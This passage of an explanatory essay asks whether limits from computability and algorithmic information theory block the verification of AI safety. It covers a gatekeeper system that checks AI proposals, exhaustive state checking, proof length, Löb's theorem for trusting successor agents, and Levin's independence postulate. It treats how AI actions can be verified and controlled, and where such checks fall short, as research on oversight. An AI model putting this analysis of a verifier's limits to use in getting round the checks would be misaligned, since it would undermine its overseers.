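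The verifier can check the plans or programs that the AI produces, as the Airlock does for the travel agency, instead of analysing the AI's weights. The framework therefore suits very different kinds of AI, but, as with the Airlock, its guarantee is only as good as the world model.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency adopted the approach in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme was meant to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of a particular field to check what other AIs propose to do there. Intended uses included balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and can state many of the limits in numbers.

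## Does algorithmic information theory apply to finite physical machines?

Algorithmic information theory applies to finite machines, because the contents of any memory have a Kolmogorov complexity. But its unprovability results depend on programs that may run forever. If a machine with finite memory stays safe from a given starting state, even a theory as weak as Robinson arithmetic can prove that it will stay safe. The obstacle for a finite machine is that this proof may be far too long for anyone to write down.

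### How many bits can a machine hold?

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is defined for any finite string x, including the contents of a computer's memory. To apply it to other physical objects, someone first has to choose how to describe them as strings. In *A Computer Scientist’s View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) applied it to whole universes by assuming that time passes in discrete steps and that the state at each step can be described in finitely many bits. Engineers build digital computers to satisfy both assumptions, though physicists may dispute whether the universe does.

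The level of detail in a machine's description can matter much more than the choice of universal computer. Suppose a computer weighs a kilogram and stores a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10^25 atoms, so a description with ten bits for each atom would be 25 trillion times as long as the stored data. Nearly all the extra bits would describe heat, which has no effect on the program. At this level of detail, the computer holds about as much information when it runs an AI as when it runs nothing, and its creators hold more than it does because they weigh more. The argument's second premise makes sense only at a level that matters for behaviour, such as the contents of files.

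Physics also sets a ceiling, known as the Bekenstein bound after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. For a system with a mass of M kilograms and a radius of R metres, Aaronson, in *Jacob Bekenstein (1947-2015)*, gives it as

number of bits ≤ about 2.6 × 10^43 × M × R

A one-kilogram computer with a radius of 10 centimetres can store at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. That many bits are enough to specify any one of the computer's distinguishable states, so an AI inside it can't hold more algorithmic information than that, apart from the bits needed to describe the computer and the laws of physics.

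Bekenstein writes in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the bound applies to a complete system whose own gravity is weak. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes why the system's energy and size are hard to define. If you count only the energy inside a region, quantum effects can make it negative, which violates the bound. If you count the energy of the complete system, you have to decide what sphere encloses all of it. These difficulties make no practical difference here, since a terabyte is about 10^29 times smaller than the limit for the one-kilogram computer.

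### What happens to Chaitin's theorem when time is limited?

Limiting memory doesn't remove the Chaitin limit, because Chaitin's theorem is already about finite strings. The statement "K(s) > 40,000" means that no program of up to 40,000 bits prints s, however long it runs. A proof of this in T would have to rule out even a program that prints s after 10^200 steps, though no physical computer could run it for that long.

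Resource-bounded complexity leaves such programs out. For a time limit of t steps, it is

K^t(x) = the smallest length of p, over all programs p such that U(p) = x within t steps

K^t(x), which limits the running time to t, is never smaller than K(x), and it falls to K(x) once t is large enough for the shortest program to finish. No general method can determine when t is large enough. Levin's Kt differs from K^t because it adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length instead of setting a limit.

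But you can always find out whether K^t(s) is greater than n:

1. list every program of up to n bits;
2. run each one for t steps;
3. check whether any of them has printed s and stopped.

If programs can be up to n = 20 bits long and each runs for at most t = 1,000,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second can run all 2.1 million or so programs in 35 minutes. With n = 60, it needs about 73 million years. Either way the calculation ends, so Robinson arithmetic can prove its result, and K^t has no Chaitin limit.

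Chaitin's proof of the limit depends on a search with unlimited time. His program goes through all possible texts until it finds a proof that some string is complex, then prints that string. Suppose it has to finish within 10^120 steps, which is far more than any real computer will perform. It can then check only texts shorter than 400 bits. A string with a complexity above 40,000 must be at least about 40,000 bits long, and any proof of its complexity has to contain the string. The search runs out of time long before it reaches such a proof, so the proof can exist without contradiction.

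### Checking every state

A machine with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states. If it is deterministic and its environment never changes, its next state depends only on its current one, so it must repeat a state within 2^N steps and then cycle through the same states forever. Observing it for 2^N steps is therefore enough to see all of its behavior.

This method can determine whether the machine does what it is required to do, as well as whether it avoids what is forbidden. If a finite machine leaves a request unanswered through a whole loop, it will never answer it, whereas an unlimited machine might still answer a waiting request later. If the environment changes but is itself a finite machine with M bits, the same method works on the combined system, which has 2^(N+M) states.

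If the inputs could be anything, a program can check every possibility instead. A boiler controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million states. If its sensor gives one of 128 readings, there are about 134 million combinations of state and reading. The program starts from the initial state, marks every state that some reading leads to, and repeats this from each newly marked state until it finds no new ones. It then checks whether any marked state sends a forbidden setting. This covers every sequence of readings the controller might receive, and an ordinary computer can do it in seconds.

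The earlier impossibility proofs used programs that run the verifier on their own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A finite machine can't do that to this verifier. To watch a machine with N bits for 2^N steps, the verifier needs about N bits for a copy of the machine and another N for a counter, and the machine doesn't have room for both. (Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply either, because it concerns all finite structures at once.)

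The verifier's program can be short, and its extra memory can start out blank, so it needs hardly any algorithmic information beyond a copy of the AI. For an AI with a memory of 20 million bits, 40 million bits are enough. A cheap memory chip supplies the space in this case, so the verifiers lack time rather than bits, contrary to the five-step argument.

### How long would that take?

A machine with 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory has about 2.6 × 10^120 states. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) that the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations in its history.

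His calculation starts from a quantum limit on speed. A system with energy E can perform at most

2E/(πħ) operations per second

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For a kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass, that is about 5 × 10^50 a second. Lloyd added up the energy of the matter within the distance that light could have travelled since the Big Bang and multiplied the resulting rate by the age of the universe. He ignored factors of up to about ten, so the match with 400 bits is only approximate. But each extra bit doubles the number of states, so an error of a factor of ten changes the size of the largest machine by three or four bits.

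Lloyd also estimated that the matter in the universe could store about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information too. He treated the second figure as provisional because there is no complete quantum theory of gravity.

Actual computers have done far less. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate in the same paper, all the computers people had built could have performed about 10^31 operations in the previous two years, enough to go through every state of a machine with 103 bits (about 13 bytes) of memory. The number of possible states of an AI with 20 million bits of memory has more than 6 million digits.

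So a method that goes through the states one at a time can't check an AI of any useful size. But the proof for the boiler filter relied on two places in the code and covered every possible core behind the filter, whatever the number of states. Proofs about seL4 and CompCert work in a similar way. We therefore can't infer the length of a machine's shortest safety proof from the fact that it has 2^20,000,000 states.

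Some finite machines probably need enormous proofs. Most computer scientists believe there is no general way to find short proofs that a machine with a compact description never reaches a forbidden state. No one has proved this, and a proof would settle a major open question about computation.

### Statements with very long proofs

In 1936 Gödel showed that some statements have a proof in T but no proof of manageable length, even though a slightly stronger system proves them in about a page. An example is a statement G that refers to itself:

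Peano arithmetic does not prove G in fewer than a googolplex symbols.

A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Suppose Peano arithmetic had a proof of G that short. G would then be false, and Peano arithmetic could refute it by checking the proof step by step, so it would prove both G and its negation. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no such short proof, and G is true.

Peano arithmetic can also prove G by checking, one by one, that each text shorter than a googolplex symbols is not a proof of G. That proof is longer than a googolplex symbols. But if we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of G about a page long.

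The same thing happens with statements that don't mention proofs. The mathematician Harvey Friedman found one about trees, meaning diagrams that branch out from a single point. It concerns lists of trees in which the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on. The statement is that some number n exists such that, in any such list of n trees, one tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic proves this, but the number of symbols in its shortest proof is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, where each 2 is the exponent of the one below. Second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, has a short proof.

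This is Gödel's speed-up theorem, and in general the difference can be as large as any computable function. The extra axiom in the first example adds almost no algorithmic information to Peano arithmetic. So if a safety proof is impossibly long, the verifiers may need one well-chosen axiom, and adding a larger amount of other information might not help.

### What can a finite agent prove about its own reasoning?

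T can't prove the safety of the earlier program that sets a boiler to maximum if it ever finds a contradiction in T. But if the program has only one gigabyte to store the text it is checking, it can never check a text longer than 8 billion bits. It is therefore safe if T has no contradiction that short, and in that case T can prove it is safe.

Logicians write Con_T(n) for the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction that is up to n symbols long. In 1979 Friedman showed that T's shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero. Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that later work raised this lower bound to about n/(log n)² for certain proof systems, up to a constant factor. Pudlák had found in the 1980s that the length is at most a polynomial in n, such as n³. If the constant were 1, the n/(log n)² bound would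 be roughly 7 million symbols for ruling out contradiction proofs up to a gigabyte long.

A polynomial is far smaller than the number of checks needed to go through every text, which is about 2^8,000,000,000 for a gigabyte. T can define truth for its sentences up to a given length, though not for all of them at once. It can then prove that, within that length, the axioms are true and each rule leads from true sentences to true ones. A short enough proof therefore can't end in a contradiction.

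The lower bound also gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T could prove its consistency for every n, it could prove Con_T(n) for any given n by substituting the number, which would add only about log n symbols to the proof. For large n, that proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

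When Löb's theorem blocks a finite agent from trusting a successor, the obstacle therefore becomes a matter of computing resources. Suppose the successor controls the boiler for a limited time and uses only proofs up to a certain length. If it proved that an action was safe and the action then sent a forbidden setting, the proof and a record of the run would together give a contradiction in T of at most m symbols, for some m that the agent can work out in advance. The agent can prove Con_T(m) in T and conclude that the successor won't send a forbidden setting through an action it has proved safe.

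But if m is 10^16, the n/(log n)² bound, again with the constant set to 1, implies that the proof of Con_T(m) needs around 3.5 trillion symbols, and it may need far more. An agent willing to accept the one-line axiom "T is consistent" would get the same assurance with no limit on time.

Proofs that T has no contradiction up to each particular length don't give T a proof that it has no contradiction of any length. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a weak theory can prove that, for every n, T proves Con_T(n), and can give a method for writing down each proof. T can prove this too. But to conclude that it has no contradiction of any length, T would have to assume that what it proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out.

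The proofs may need to be much longer when the successor uses a stronger logic than its parent. Suppose the successor reasons in T plus the axiom "T is consistent". The parent can still prove in T that the successor's logic has no contradiction of up to n symbols, by checking every text of that length. Pudlák conjectures that T has no proofs of polynomial length for these statements, as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) also reports. Proving such conjectures is likely to be very hard, since Pudlák notes that it would imply P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If he is right, a finite agent has the resources to justify trusting limited stretches of reasoning like its own, but may not have enough to do the same for a stronger successor's.

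### Does thermodynamics forbid deciding the undecidable?

The proposer of the 10 kg and 12 kg agents argued that the halting problem is a physical limit rather than a mathematical one. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that someone who tries to decide the undecidable is "breaking a law of thermodynamics" by acting as though they had infinite entropy to compute with. In his view, an agent can settle more and more halting questions as it learns.

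A finite machine can't store a complete answer to the halting problem, because the answer contains infinitely many bits and the Bekenstein bound allows only finitely many. But thermodynamics limits only how many bits a machine can store, not which ones. A million-bit memory could hold the first million bits of the halting probability Ω as easily as a million coin flips. Those bits would be enough to determine whether any program of up to a million bits halts, but nobody has a way to find out what they are.

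No program can solve the halting problem, however much energy and memory it has, because the limit is mathematical. Physics is relevant only to whether something other than a program could do better.

The commenter who had brought up Ω also gave a general reason to doubt that an agent can learn its digits from the world. Suppose observations of a computable world could eventually confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never halts, without ever making a mistake. You could then run any program while simulating the world, until either the program halted or the simulated observations confirmed that it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A computable world can still contain some digits of Ω if its laws or starting state happen to include them, but it can't produce an unlimited number of them.

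Another commenter objected to the proposer's idea of treating a program as endless once it has run for a very long time in what looks like a growing loop, because busy beavers look the same before they stop. The same commenter asked why it matters whether a program eventually stops if it will run on a physical machine, since a program that takes too long to answer is as useless as one that never does. For safety, the equivalent question is whether an AI will break a rule within the time it could possibly run, which is decidable in principle.

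### Levin's postulate

Leonid Levin's *Forbidden Information* (2013) gives a more careful version of the idea that physics stands in the way. It starts from a gap in Gödel's theorem. Under the theorem, no program can list axioms that complete Peano arithmetic, meaning that they settle every question without contradiction. Gödel himself thought that mathematicians might do what no machine can, because new axioms keep becoming evident to them.

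Some tasks that no program can do are easy by other means. For example, no program can keep producing longer and longer incompressible strings, but you can by rolling dice. Levin describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, but that you can complete with 99% probability by tossing a coin to choose one axiom from each pair in a given list. So a proof that no program can complete Peano arithmetic doesn't rule out completing it by other means.

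To close the gap, Levin measures the information that two strings share:

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

The algorithmic mutual information of two strings X and Y is the number of bits you save by describing them together instead of separately. Two copies of the same million coin flips share about a million bits, while records of two independent sets of flips share almost none. Running a fixed program on Y can increase the information it shares with X by at most a constant. Adding random bits to Y could increase it further, but the chance of gaining k bits this way is about 1 in 2^k.

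Levin then proves that any consistent way of answering all questions of up to n bits shares nearly n bits of information with the first digits of one particular sequence, which can be taken to be Ω. This holds even if the answers to questions that Peano arithmetic leaves open are made up. A program that tosses coins therefore has only a tiny chance of answering all the questions consistently.

To rule out every other physical method, Levin adds an assumption, which he calls the independence postulate. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines X, and a k-bit instruction is enough to locate Y in the physical world, then

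I(X : Y) < k + n + c

for some small constant c. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to define "the first million digits of Ω", and a 128-bit internet address leads to a certain file. By the postulate, the file shares fewer than 1,128 + c bits with those digits, however large it is. The length of the address has to count, because a library of every possible million-bit file would contain the right one. But the directions to its shelf would be about a million bits long.

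Levin says the postulate is unprovable and compares it to the physical principle that you can't get power from uniform heat. He supports it by observing that scientists explain complicated processes in terms of simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and that neither kind creates shared information. A physical process that violated the postulate would need an elementary source that nobody could explain further. Levin can't exclude such a source, but there is no sign of one. The law of thermodynamics that the proposer cites is a fair analogy, but the postulate doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

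Epstein's *Extending Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* applies the postulate to formal systems. Chaitin's theorem allows a system to prove the exact complexity of a large but finite number of strings. Epstein shows that a system that proves the exact complexity of 2^n strings shares about n bits of information with the halting sequence, the list of which programs stop. By the postulate, locating such a system in the physical world would take an instruction of about n bits. For 2^1,000 strings, that is about 1,000 bits, so people are unlikely ever to find the system. For a million strings, it is only about 20 bits, which rules out very little. A safety proof for a particular AI doesn't usually depend on the exact complexity of anything.

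The postulate strengthens the limit on universal verifiers. A verifier that correctly judges every program of up to 20 million bits must contain nearly 20 million bits of information about Ω. If Levin is right, its creators can't get this information by training a neural network, running an evolutionary process, studying nature or trusting their mathematical intuition. An AI can't get it either, so it may come to hold more algorithmic information than its creators without gaining any advantage over them on undecidable questions. For example, it can grow from 20 million bits to 20 billion by reading, but almost none of the new bits will help it answer the halting questions that its creators can't.

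The postulate constrains a verifier much less if the verifier may refuse. The kernel that guarded the boiler needed a proof checker and the creators' belief that T is consistent. "T is consistent" is a short statement about programs that never stop, so it fits easily within the few hundred bits the postulate allows.

Levin's postulate also sets no real limit on questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Consider a table that lists, for every program of up to 20 million bits, whether it sends the boiler a forbidden setting within 10^120 steps. A short program can calculate the whole table, so the table holds almost no algorithmic information and can't share much with Ω. The postulate therefore doesn't rule out having the table, but there isn't enough time or space in the universe to compute and store its more than 2^20,000,000 entries.
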